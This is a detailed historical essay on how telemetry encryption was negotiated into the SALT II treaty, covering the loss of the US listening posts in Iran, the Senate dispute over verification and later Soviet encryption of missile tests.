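If both countries had encrypted all their telemetry from 1974, Soviet analysts would have lost the signals their trawlers could pick up, and with them some evidence about accuracy and reliability. They would still have had the budgets, the hearings, the trade press and the contractors' telephone calls. American analysts would have lost their main source on throw-weight and much of their evidence on guidance. Radar and photographs could have only partly replaced these, and there were no Soviet hearings to read. The United States would therefore have lost much more information than the Soviet Union.

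In the Soviet view, the United States had chosen to publish its military budget, and this did not entitle it to Soviet missile data. Soviet engineers sent telemetry for their own use, and the Americans, without permission, intercepted it from a mountain in Iran. No treaty in force before 1979 mentioned telemetry. The Air Force regulation of 1971 rested on much the same principle, since it treated readings from a missile test as a military secret. The principle became harder to defend once the two governments began negotiating limits on the weight and payload of missiles, which can be measured from telemetry but not from satellite photographs.

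## How telemetry encryption became a treaty rule

SALT II limited how much missiles could weigh, and analysts could estimate weight only from flight data. The two governments therefore had to decide whether a country testing a missile could keep that data secret. American officials took up the question in 1977. By the spring of 1979 the negotiators had agreed on a sentence that allows encryption except where it impedes checks on the treaty, but they did not agree on which data the exception covered.

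### What analysts had to measure

Carter's negotiators wanted to slow the replacement of old missiles with better ones, so they needed a rule for when a modified missile became a new one. Under Article IV of the *SALT II Text*, each side could test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, meaning one no heavier than the SS-19. A missile counted as new if it differed from the types flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in the type of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

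Satellites can photograph the length and diameter of a missile outside its silo, but limits on those two dimensions alone would still have allowed considerable improvement. A missile 4.9 per cent longer and 4.9 per cent wider than the old one has 15 per cent more volume, which its designers could fill with propellant. The limit on launch-weight prevents this. American officials had faced the same problem before with silos. In *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994), the transcript of a conference of former officials from both sides, one American recalled that a small allowed increase in silo dimensions had turned out to permit a much larger increase in volume.

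| What the treaty limited | Margin | Main evidence available from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Length and largest diameter | 5% | Satellite photographs |
| Number of stages | No change | Breaks in the acceleration trace, radar |
| Propellant in each stage | No change between liquid and solid | Engine readings, shape of the acceleration trace |
| Launch-weight | 5% | Acceleration, combined with tank size or fuel flow |
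| Throw-weight | 5% | Acceleration just before the last main engine stops |
| Re-entry vehicles on the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18 | At most 4, 6 and 10 | Acceleration of the post-boost vehicle, radar and cameras near Kamchatka |

Checking the exceptions to the 5 per cent rule required even more data. An existing missile was allowed to fly more than 5 per cent lighter than before if it carried fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys, or if it carried less propellant as well. When a flight was unusually light, an analyst had to find out why by counting the releases and estimating how much propellant the missile had burned. The treaty did not limit fuel flow, but without fuel readings it was hard to tell a permitted light flight from a new missile.

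The treaty allowed a development period for the one new type. After the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, the missile's dimensions and weights could not change by more than 5 per cent. Between any two of the last twelve launches in the period, they could not differ by more than 10 per cent. Each government had to tell the other the dates of the first launch and of the launch that ended the period, but it did not have to declare the missile's weight, so the other side had to measure the starting value itself.

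A 5 per cent change is smaller than the likely error in an estimate from one flight, but analysts could reduce the error by averaging several flights. Suppose, for illustration, that the random error in a throw-weight estimate is 6 per cent per flight. If analysts compare the average of twelve old flights with the average of twelve new ones, the error in the difference is about 2.4 per cent, and a 5 per cent change begins to be detectable. With only three readable flights in each group, the error is 4.9 per cent, and they would probably miss the change. A tester could therefore hide a modification without encrypting every flight.

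### From a total ban to a partial one

In early July 1977 the Special Coordination Committee, a White House body separate from the Standing Consultative Commission, met to prepare for the talks. Its agenda listed telemetry encryption under "deliberate concealment". According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, the committee decided to seek a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and "encapsulation", which means storing the data in a capsule instead of transmitting it. CIA director Stansfield Turner reserved judgment on whether to put this to the Soviets yet. The summary gives no reason, but a formal proposal would have shown Moscow how much the United States valued the signals.

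Accounts differ on whether Soviet engineers had encrypted telemetry before 1978. Robinson reported that the United States had complained in the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT I about Soviet encryption, which then stopped until 1978. In *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979), a *Washington Post* article, officials said that the Soviets had not encoded their test data until July 1978. Robinson's version fits the 1977 agenda better, though the committee may have been planning ahead.

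The committee also chose a very strict definition of a new type, which would have covered any ICBM with a new booster, a different payload or a changed guidance system. The final treaty kept limits on the booster and the payload but dropped guidance, which later affected what a tester could encrypt.

Vance and Gromyko argued over new types in Geneva on 12 and 13 July 1978. According to the Office of the Historian, Moscow had proposed allowing each side one new ICBM with a single warhead. Vance called this one-sided, because the Soviet Union was planning such a missile and the United States was not. He offered to let each side test one new ICBM, with one warhead or several, but deploy none before 1986. Gromyko asked whether Washington would accept the Soviet terms on the Backfire, on cruise missiles per bomber and on the timing of reductions if Moscow agreed to let each side test and deploy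 one such missile. The two ministers left the definition of a new type to their delegations. The treaty's ICBM rule is close to the one Gromyko described.

Sixteen days later, on 29 July, Soviet crews flew an SS-18 that sent much of its telemetry in code. Kaiser's sources said that it was the version with one very large warhead, which was giving Soviet engineers trouble, and that the coded readings came from the re-entry vehicle.

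By late September 1978 the American delegation had proposed a written understanding that would commit both sides not to deny telemetry deliberately, "such as through the use of telemetry encryption", in a way that impeded verification. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, sent to Carter on 29 September, contains the wording. Washington had therefore moved from the total ban of 1977 to a partial one, in nearly the words that Carter and Brezhnev signed.

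Moscow did not accept the proposal that autumn. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the White House*, Vance reported telling Brezhnev that he was disappointed by "backward movement" on telemetry. The telegram's text is undated, but the source notes in the State Department's *July–December 1978* place Vance's visit between 21 and 24 October.

Turner had hesitated in 1977, but after this refusal he called for a total ban. Beecher (1978) reported in the *Boston Globe* article *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* that Turner had warned the White House he would be duty-bound to tell senators how hard the treaty would be to verify. This was a serious threat because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

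Burt (1979) reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* that some officials complained Turner had exaggerated the value of telemetry and set back the talks, and that other agencies had doubted that a firm stand would help. If only the re-entry vehicle's readings were encrypted, the doubters had a good case about the July test, because analysts could still read the booster's channels and work out the launch-weight and throw-weight. But the finished treaty also limited the weight of re-entry vehicles. An existing missile type could not carry re-entry vehicles lighter than those it had already flown, and on some single-warhead missiles the vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Readings from the re-entry vehicle bear directly on those rules. Turner also had to consider that engineers who could encrypt one part of a missile's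 signal could encrypt the rest.

The American demands made Soviet officials suspicious. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said at the 1994 conference that the Americans kept asking for concessions because, they said, the Senate would otherwise reject the treaty. His government held a special discussion of these requests in the autumn of 1978. Vance answered that verification really was a major political issue, because opponents would say that nobody could be sure the Soviets were not cheating.

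### Geneva, 21 to 23 December 1978

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva just before Christmas, and many people expected them to finish the treaty there. According to Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*, two key members of the American delegation had already flown home for the holidays, and the White House had told the television networks that Carter might make a major statement.

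On the first day, 21 December, Gromyko seemed to accept that the two sides could agree on a principle banning any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. Vance tried to confirm this the next morning, as he reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978). Gromyko said that a phrase in the Soviet draft beginning with "provided" placed a real obligation on his government, and that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider any disputes. But Gromyko had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, and Vance wanted him to acknowledge that withholding it could impede verification. The heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, left to work on the wording.

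On 23 December Vance and Gromyko talked for three hours, mostly alone and without interpreters. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance (1978) reported that he had read out a paragraph of his instructions on telemetry and stated that "the 29 July practice" would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, reaffirmed that he accepted the modified language, and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The mood had soured over other issues, including pilotless aircraft, and Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

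Gromyko's silence was weak evidence of agreement. He had not signed anything or repeated Vance's statement, and the only account of the exchange is Vance's. He also may not have understood the technical point. Dobrynin recalled that Gromyko usually spoke without notes but read from his papers on highly technical matters, and that neither of them could judge the points the generals called important. If Vance had asked for a written answer, it would have come from the General Staff and might well have been a refusal. A verbal statement let the Americans say later that they had given notice.

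The Soviets encrypted telemetry from a second SS-18 test on 21 December, the day the talks opened, according to both Burt and Kaiser. Vance raised the July test with Gromyko two days later, but his message of 23 December does not mention the new one, perhaps because the analysts had not finished with the recordings. Gromyko may not have known about it either, since Soviet diplomats, according to Dobrynin, learned very little about what their military was doing. By the end of January the United States had told Moscow that the 21 December test was an example of what the new provision would ban. According to Burt, Moscow had not replied.

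The Soviet Union conducted a third test with encrypted telemetry, and possibly more, in April 1979. This became public in May, when the conservative journalist John Lofton asked at a White House briefing about an SS-18 test with 29 of its 31 radio channels encrypted. Officials told Kaiser that a test flight sent back more than 1,000 channels, while an official had told Robinson that an ICBM test had about 50. They were evidently counting different things, and Lofton's 31 may have been only the channels from the re-entry vehicle.

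Accounts also differ on when Moscow accepted the rule. Burt dates the agreement to December 1978 and Kaiser to April 1979. Both can be right. Gromyko accepted the wording in December, subject to Politburo approval. In April, according to officials Kaiser cites, the Soviet side accepted the American view that the ban applied to tests of new or modified missiles. That understanding is not in the signed text, which bans encryption that impedes verification.

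The April understanding also weakened what Vance had told Gromyko. In December and January the United States had held that coded SS-18 tests like the one on 29 July would break the rule. In May, after a test of the same kind, an official told Kaiser that the United States did not care whether the Soviets encrypted data from this old missile "for the next 10 years". The administration was about to ask the Senate to approve the treaty and had reason to play down the incident. A Senate aide who opposed SALT II asked how anyone could be sure a test involved an old missile if the revealing data was in code. Officials replied that the United States could use listening equipment and satellites to recognise a familiar test even with some of the telemetry encrypted.

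### What the clause permits

Article XV first gives each side the right to use national technical means of verification and bans interference with them. Its third paragraph repeats the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification. The negotiators added several agreed interpretations, called Agreed Statements and Common Understandings. The Second Common Understanding leaves each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information", including encryption, but forbids deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

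To prove a violation, an accuser has to show that the denial of telemetry was deliberate and that it impeded verification. Encryption is almost always deliberate, so disputes were bound to be about whether it impeded verification, which depends on what else the accuser can observe. If radar and the unencrypted channels are enough to establish a missile's throw-weight, encrypting the other channels does not impede verification. The same encrypted flight might have been permissible while the CIA had its posts in Iran and a violation after it lost them.

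Charging a violation was awkward. To show that a coded channel had impeded verification, American officials would have had to explain what they could not learn without it, and that would have told the Soviets which gaps to exploit. The Soviets could also deny that the data had anything to do with the treaty. Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could act only if both governments agreed.

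The clause still gave the Americans some solid arguments. The third paragraph of Article XV exempts existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, but not in testing, so Moscow could not defend encryption as an established practice. Another Common Understanding states that the ban on concealment applies to testing. By signing, the Soviet government also gave up its claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, because the clause makes sense only if withholding telemetry can sometimes impede verification.

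### Why the treaty has no list of channels

Burt reported that some officials wanted the provision to specify which information the United States needed, and feared that Moscow could otherwise keep withholding key data about new missiles. Such a list would have prevented many later arguments. Beecher's sources described the October proposal as an understanding about which data a tester could and could not scramble, but the text in Brzezinski's memorandum contains only the general principle.

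Neither government wanted to give up encryption altogether. Soviet negotiators argued that they should be free to encrypt data on accuracy, for example, because the treaty did not limit accuracy. The US Air Force had planned to encrypt its own telemetry in 1972 and had the same interest in hiding how well its guidance worked. A rule that listed the data they could not encrypt and left them free to encrypt the rest would have suited both sides, if they could have agreed on the list.

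American intelligence had a strong reason not to list specific readings. A list that named fuel flow and chamber pressure would have confirmed that American analysts could identify those readings in an unlabeled signal. Soviet engineers could then have disguised them or moved them to other channels. The engineers already knew that the Americans were listening, but not necessarily how much the analysts understood.

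A list would also have been hard to draw up, because the same reading can serve two purposes. The acceleration record of a post-boost vehicle helps in estimating both the weight of each warhead, which the treaty limits, and accuracy, which it does not. Neither side could have released that record for only one of these purposes.

### General Rowny's objection

General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, called the compromise a "Catch 22" in *Engineer Memoirs*, a long interview about his career. The Soviets promised not to encrypt any information that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to put the things the Americans cared about into the provisions. Rowny described the result as "a meaningless exercise" and said the Americans conceded in December 1978.

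Rowny remembered the American position as "No encryption, period". That matches the July 1977 decision and Turner's demand in late 1978, but by September 1978 the delegation had proposed a ban tied to verification. The United States had therefore given up the total ban before the December meeting, at least in its formal proposals.

His objection is strongest on guidance. Under the committee's 1977 definition, a missile with a changed guidance system would have counted as a new type, so telemetry about guidance would have been relevant to verification. Once the negotiators dropped guidance from the definition, the Soviets could encrypt that telemetry with little risk of breaking the rule. This was a loss because American fears for the Minuteman silos depended mainly on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, though an official told Robinson that the United States had a secret method of judging accuracy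 without telemetry.

Rowny was less convincing on weight. The provisions do cover launch-weight, throw-weight, propellant type, the number of stages, and the number and weight of re-entry vehicles. Encrypting telemetry about these would break the rule if analysts had no other way to check the limits.

Without the vague rule, the treaty would probably have had no rule about telemetry at all, only the general ban on concealment, which Moscow had argued did not cover telemetry. A total ban on encryption had little chance, because the Soviets had already refused even the partial wording in October. With the clause, the United States could at least complain about a particular test and cite a sentence that mentioned encryption. The clause did not guarantee that a complaint would succeed, and a senator who assumed it banned encryption would have misread it.

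Accepting the vague wording had a drawback for the United States. The first half of the clause states a right to encrypt, which no earlier agreement had spelled out, so a Soviet negotiator could cite it whenever an American cited the second half.

### Recording on board instead of transmitting

A missile can also keep its data from eavesdroppers by recording it instead of broadcasting it. On 16 April 1979 Robinson reported that Soviet engineers were developing what American officials called a "tape bucket" and might already have tested one on an ICBM. When a stage finished burning, the missile would eject a capsule that would parachute down with a recording of that part of the flight. The re-entry vehicles would carry recordings of the final phase and parachute down in the target area. Robinson's source claimed that the Soviets had worked on the idea since learning how much the United States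 relied on intercepted telemetry.

Such a system would have defeated every listening post and satellite. But Soviet engineers would have lost a large advantage of radio, because an exploding missile might have destroyed its recording. Recovery crews would have had to find capsules scattered along the route. Engineers also cannot observe a re-entry vehicle's normal descent all the way to the ground if it opens a parachute. The system would have been most attractive late in a test programme, when few flights fail.

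An official told Robinson that the draft treaty did not specifically rule out the tape bucket. The White House committee had foreseen the problem in 1977 and included encapsulation in the total ban it wanted, but the final clause does not use the word. American lawyers could still have argued that the clause covers encapsulation, because it bans "deliberate denial of telemetric information" and gives encryption only as an example. A Soviet lawyer could have replied that the clause regulates how a missile transmits its data and does not require it to transmit any.

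## The loss of the Iranian listening posts and the argument over verification

While American and Soviet negotiators were settling the last points of SALT II, a revolution in Iran closed the two CIA posts best placed to monitor launches from Tyuratam. The posts, at Behshahr near the Caspian coast and at Kabkan on a mountain in the north-east, depended on the Shah, who left Iran in January 1979.

The Americans abandoned Behshahr on 31 January, the day before Ayatollah Khomeini returned from exile. Kabkan lasted a few weeks longer. Revolutionaries held its technicians captive until late February, and by 2 March all 22 had left Iran, according to the US government. The technicians told reporters that the post had been vital for checking Soviet compliance with a SALT treaty. A new telescope at Kabkan, built to detect Soviet lasers aimed at satellites, had never gone into operation.

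Two American correspondents visited Behshahr in May. A report reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists describes about 50 Iranian airmen guarding the site, with orders to keep everything as the Americans had left it. The air conditioning was still cooling the radar dome, and six unused drums for destroying documents stood beside it. A source told the reporters that the secret coding equipment had been "taken care of". Without technicians to run it, the post collected no intelligence.

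### What the United States could no longer hear

The sites in Turkey received nothing from a missile launched at Tyuratam until it was more than 300 kilometres up. When the United States lost the Iranian sites, it therefore lost its ground recordings of most of the powered flight, including the moments when one stage shut down and the next ignited. These were the recordings analysts most needed to estimate launch-weight.

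Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) quotes Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying that the posts had also provided a "24-hour tip-off process" that was critical to verification. Ships and aircraft had to be in position before a missile arrived, so losing this warning could also mean losing data from the end of the flight. Graham added that listeners in Turkey could not replace the posts because the Caucasus Mountains blocked the signals. He was right that Turkey could not replace them, but the curve of the Earth was a greater obstacle than the mountains. A listener at sea level cannot see a peak 5.6 kilometres high from more than about 270 kilometres away, and Tyuratam was some 2,000 kilometres from the Turkish sites.

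The United States could still count launchers from satellite photographs. It could also count MIRVed missiles without looking inside the silos. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, Soviet crews had put single-warhead missiles in the same fields as MIRVed ones. Johnson (1998) recounts in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the Americans insisted on counting every missile there as MIRVed, while the Soviets replied that a domed antenna visible from space distinguished the two kinds. The treaty adopted the American rule.

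Shemya, the ships and the Cobra Ball aircraft still covered the re-entry. In *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979), a pair of opposing newspaper articles, Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the Shemya radar could track descending warheads well enough for analysts to calculate throw-weight. Analysts can estimate a re-entry vehicle's weight from radar measurements of how much the air slows it, but throw-weight also includes the stage that released it, so his claim was optimistic. Analysts had used a calculation of this kind when they wrongly credited the SS-8 with an 11-tonne warhead.

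How much of the early flight the Rhyolite satellites could recover from their much weaker signal remains secret.

### The SS-18 test of April 1979

In late April officials released information meant to reassure the Senate. According to The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979), a Reuters story, the United States had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to Kamchatka the previous Thursday, after the posts at Kabkan and Behshahr had closed. The sources added that American information on a more sophisticated test on 26 December had also come from outside Iran, although both posts were still working then.

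This was good evidence that the United States would notice a test and could follow the missile, but much weaker evidence that it could judge the missile's weight. Radar can track a missile even when nobody can read its telemetry, and analysts had watched the SS-18 for years. The April flight may even have been the SS-18 test that became public in May, in which 29 of the missile's 31 radio channels were encrypted. A new missile from Tyuratam, with no earlier flights for comparison, would have been harder to judge. Senator John Glenn, a former astronaut and moderate Democrat who had studied the question closely, said that the administration's assurances had not convinced him.

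### One year or five

CIA director Stansfield Turner said in mid-April that losing the posts had impaired America's ability to detect cheating, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. Newspapers reported that he had also told senators in secret that full recovery would take until 1984.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown answered on 17 April in a statement printed in the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed that regaining all of the lost capability would take until 1983 or 1984, but said that regaining enough "to verify adequately" would take about a year, depending on how quickly new systems were ready. The next day he told a television interviewer that the United States would be able to verify the treaty from the moment it took effect.

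Brown and Turner therefore agreed about the equipment. A CIA spokesman gave the same two figures, five years and one year, and said that much of what the Iranian posts had collected was irrelevant to the treaty. The White House was angry with Turner anyway. Burt (1979) reported in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* that Turner had refused to tell journalists whether the treaty could be verified, calling this a "political question", and would say only how well his agency could monitor each provision. Some officials also blamed him for the gap, because he had reportedly vetoed earlier proposals to replace the stations with satellites.

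Turner sensibly distinguished monitoring from verification. Monitoring is finding out what the other side is doing, and intelligence officers can state how confident they are in their findings. Verification also involves deciding how much undetected cheating the country can tolerate, and that decision belonged to the president and the Senate.

Brown's estimate was shorter because each new or modified ICBM would need about 20 test flights over several years. Analysts could miss some flights entirely and still judge the missile from the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the random error in a throw-weight estimate is 6 per cent per flight, and that analysts already have good data from 12 flights of the old missile. If they can read all 20 flights of the new one, the error in the estimated difference between the two missiles is about 2.2 per cent. If they can read only five, it is about 3.2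 per cent. With only five, a 5 per cent increase in throw-weight would look suspicious but could not be proved, while a 15 per cent increase would still stand out.

By this reasoning, verification was adequate because a violation too small to detect was also too small to matter. A Soviet missile 6 per cent heavier than the rules allowed would have broken the treaty without noticeably changing the threat to American silos. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, applied the same test at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in the summer of 1979, published that year as *The SALT II Treaty*. He had withheld his support until intelligence officials briefed him, and then testified that no "militarily significant" violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, could escape detection.

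Brown's argument accounts for flights that nobody recorded, because analysts could average over 20 flights, but not for a part of the flight that no antenna could receive on any test. If the first stage was always out of range, analysts would have needed another source for launch-weight, such as the satellites or an estimate from the missile's dimensions. Brown said only that the evidence would come from "a variety of monitoring systems", which he could not describe in public.

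The timing also supported the critics' case. The treaty was to expire at the end of 1985, so by Brown's own dates the United States would regain its full capability with only a year or two of the treaty left. Meyer (1979), in the newspaper column *The Verification Gap*, called the period before then a "gaping four-year hole".

In a letter of 1 August to Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, Turner wrote that the agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few provisions that they could not monitor so well, he believed that the risk of being caught would make cheating unattractive, which was a judgment about Soviet motives that no listening post could have confirmed. He did not name these provisions in public, and he never used the word "verify".

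### U-2 flights over Turkey

The quickest substitute for the Iranian posts was the U-2 spy plane, which the administration wanted to fly over eastern Turkey during Soviet tests. Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit would allow the flights only if Moscow agreed first. The Washington Post's *U.S. in Moscow Broaches SALT Verification Flights* (1979) reported that an American official raised the matter with the Soviet government in May. Carter and Brezhnev discussed it in Vienna without reaching agreement, and Moscow declined in early July.

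Soviet negotiators had called U-2 flights espionage during the talks on the 1972 agreements, but Washington now needed the Soviet government to accept the aircraft as a legitimate means of verification. The American ambassador in Ankara, Ronald Spiers, told Ecevit that Moscow could not openly approve but was unlikely to cause trouble. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State*, Ecevit disagreed, saying on 19 September that a senior Soviet official had just told visiting Turkish parliamentarians of his "rigid" opposition to the flights. Ecevit had his own reasons for caution too, and the New York Times' *Ecevit Called Irate on Spy-Flight Plea* reported his anger that Washington seemed to be linking the flights to promised economic aid.

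The Americans had meanwhile offered a less notorious aircraft, the WB-57, which they had used for atmospheric research. This made things worse because the aircraft would be based in Turkey with a Turkish crew member on board, which would involve the country more deeply in a treaty it had not signed. Ecevit suggested improving the existing ground stations instead, but Spiers replied that the stations could not receive the required signals. Spiers reported to Washington that they were "back to square one".

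Paul Henze, of the National Security Council staff, saw severe bad faith in the Soviet conduct. He asked why Moscow was frightening the Turks out of helping if it wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. A less sinister explanation is that the Soviet government had never accepted spy planes near its borders as a means of verification. The crisis of 1960 began when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 from a unit based in Turkey. Even so, the Soviet refusal to accept the flights weakened the treaty's supporters in the Senate.

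### Norway, China and a new satellite

By July the administration was also considering improved listening stations in Norway, combined with a better satellite. Oberdorfer (1979), in *Soviet Union Declines to Accept U2 Flights Over Turkey*, reported that Prime Minister Odvar Nordli was willing to take part if both superpowers wanted it, which could have given Moscow another veto. Radio Moscow attacked the plan within days. Norway was also badly placed to monitor launches from Tyuratam. Its north-eastern tip is about 900 kilometres from Plesetsk, close enough to receive signals from a missile about 65 kilometres up, but more than 3,000 kilometres from Tyuratam.

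In April 1979 Deng Xiaoping told visiting American senators that China could host monitoring equipment if Chinese staff ran it. Two years later American newspapers reported that such stations were working in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. The sites usually named, Korla and Qitai, are about as far from Tyuratam as the Turkish posts were, but they were better placed because missiles bound for Kamchatka at first flew toward them. The administration could hardly use the Chinese offer in the 1979 Senate debate, because it had no station to show.

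The table compares the options by how high a missile launched from Tyuratam would have to climb before each could receive its signal. The heights come from the same horizon formula as before, with distances measured on the map.

| Option | First signal from Tyuratam | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kabkan, for comparison | About 60 km up | Lost in February 1979 |
| U-2 at 20 km over eastern Turkey | About 110 km | Moscow refused, so Turkey did too |
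| WB-57 at 14 km over eastern Turkey | About 130 km | Turkey refused |
| Xinjiang | 200 to 250 km | Working by 1981 |
| Better Turkish ground stations | Over 300 km | Turkey was willing, but they were too far away |
| Norway | About 900 km | Useful only for Plesetsk |
| New satellite | On the launch pad | Not before 1984 |

Because it flew lower than the U-2, the WB-57 would have missed about 20 kilometres more of the missile's climb. Meyer, who gives the WB-57's altitude as 45,000 feet, thought it clearly less effective, but the difference between the two aircraft was small compared with the gap between either one and a ground station in Turkey. Neither would have fully replaced Kabkan, but both would have recorded most of an SS-18's second stage and so could have shown its weight at burnout.

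A satellite was the only option expected to restore full coverage without another government's permission. Turner told the Senate that a suitable one could not be in orbit before 1984. In January 1985 the space shuttle carried a secret payload that press reports identified as a new signals-interception satellite, which suggests his estimate was about right.

### The argument in the Senate

The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported it, said in July that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the committee's vote and on the floor, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). Verification was a secondary matter for some opponents. Charles Kupperman, an analyst at the Committee on the Present Danger, argued in his half of *The Battle Over Verification* that a bad agreement would still be bad if it were fully verifiable. Senator Jake Garn of Utah said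 that losing the Iranian posts had made verification impossible. Better listening posts would probably not have persuaded either man to support the treaty.

Glenn, by contrast, said he wanted to vote for the treaty, and the administration expected undecided senators to follow him. In April he had planned to make three proposals in a speech at the christening of a Trident submarine. He cut them after a half-hour phone call from Carter, who was furious that a senator would offer bargaining points during the negotiations. Rosalynn Carter, also at the ceremony, told the crowd that any SALT treaty her husband signed would be verifiable.

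By July Glenn was considering three reservations to the Senate's approval. The first would urge Moscow not to encrypt any telemetry. The second would require the administration to tell Congress whenever it took a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission. Only the third, which required advance notice of every ICBM test, would bind the Soviet Union. The treaty already required notice of some launches, but not of single launches that stayed within Soviet territory, as most tests did. Advance notice would have let the Americans put their aircraft, ships and satellites in place for each test, which would have made up for the lost tip-off but not for the lost signals. State Department officials expected Moscow to refuse.

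Brown told the Foreign Relations Committee that developing an ICBM took about a decade and 20 to 30 test flights, and that a secret programme was therefore inconceivable. He was right that the Soviet Union could not hide a new missile altogether, but Glenn was worried about whether analysts could prove that a missile they had seen many times exceeded a 5 per cent limit. He complained that Brown played down telemetry while the analysts called it the key.

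Kupperman also worried about the satellites because a former CIA clerk had sold the Soviets the technical manual of the KH-11, the best American photographic satellite, for $3,000. The Soviets now knew what it could see on each pass, which might help crews hide equipment for an hour but not a missile field that took months to build. His stronger point was that photographs could not reveal the range of a Soviet cruise missile or the type of warhead it carried.

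John McCloy, who had coordinated arms control for President Kennedy and supported the treaty, told the committee that American intelligence would have less access to Soviet forces if it failed. He also doubted that the Soviets would risk cheating on an agreement that confirmed their equality with the United States. Some of that access would have been protected even without SALT II, because the ABM Treaty of 1972 would have stayed in force and already forbade interference with the satellites used to verify it. SALT II added detailed rules on concealment, encryption and counting.

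The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted a version of this argument. In October 1979 it found that SALT II improved the American ability to monitor the forces the treaty limited, because without a treaty the Soviets could conceal whatever they liked. This finding compared the treaty with having no treaty, and left open Glenn's question of whether the remaining equipment could verify compliance with the limits on new missiles.

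On 9 November the Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty by nine votes to six, with Glenn voting against it. On 20 December ten members of the Armed Services Committee adopted a report that called the treaty, as it stood, contrary to the country's security interests. The other seven abstained.

By then the treaty was in trouble for reasons unrelated to telemetry. General Alexander Haig, who had just retired as NATO's commander, had urged the Senate to delay it until the government committed more money to defence. In September the administration announced that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba. The long delay in spotting it gave critics a new reason to doubt American intelligence, although finding a brigade is very different from monitoring a missile test. In November Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran.

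Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and within days Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty. According to Johnson, American intelligence had given general warnings of an invasion from September and specific ones at least ten days ahead. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and Carter probably did not have 67 votes even before the invasion.

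## How encryption was judged after the treaty was signed

In 1981 the Reagan administration made clear that it would not ratify SALT II, though both governments still said they would observe its terms. Around that time, Soviet engineers began encrypting far more of their test data.

### How much the Soviet engineers encrypted

The US government kept its own measurements secret, so the published figures come from leaks and from people with a stake in the argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a newsletter by two analysts who favoured arms control, reported encryption levels between 30 and 98 per cent and named the SS-24 and SS-25 ICBMs and the SS-N-20, a submarine-launched missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), from the other side of the debate, put the figure for the SS-25 at more than 90 per cent. Reagan wrote of "almost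 total encryption" in a directive of early 1987, published as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

The highest figures came from Senator James McClure of Idaho, whose *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984) listed six missiles with 95 to 100 per cent of their telemetry encrypted. The list warrants some caution because in it McClure also accused Soviet factories of building 32 to 36 Backfire bombers a year, whereas the government's photo-interpreters had counted 30 or 31.

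These percentages don't show which readings the engineers left unencrypted. At 90 per cent, about five of a test missile's 50 or so channels stayed readable. An analyst could still estimate the payload if one of the five carried acceleration, but not if all five carried temperatures.

Two explanations for the increase are plausible, and the timing fits both. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, said in the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) that in his "subjective view" the Soviets encrypted more when Washington said it would not ratify the treaty. The Soviet Union was also beginning to test new missiles, which it had more reason to hide, and the treaty allowed it to hide their accuracy.

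According to the Federation of American Scientists, American engineers had also encrypted telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and one single-warhead ICBM, and had used capsules to recover readings taken during re-entry.

The harm Soviet encryption did to American monitoring depended on what else analysts could see. The newsletter called telemetry a "secondary, redundant" source, but Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, quoted a secret 1984 government report that said there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data" on the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. The newsletter was right about counting missiles, which satellites could do, but the secret report was closer to the truth about weights, the subject of the main dispute.

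### The SS-25 and the forgotten SS-13

In late October 1982 Soviet crews at Plesetsk began testing the SS-24, which carried ten warheads. Moscow declared it the one new type that SALT II allowed. On 8 February 1983 Soviet crews flew another missile from Plesetsk, the SS-25, which had three solid-fuel stages and a single warhead. A truck could carry and launch it. When the United States asked what it was, the Soviet Union called it a modernised version of the SS-13, which was first tested in 1965.

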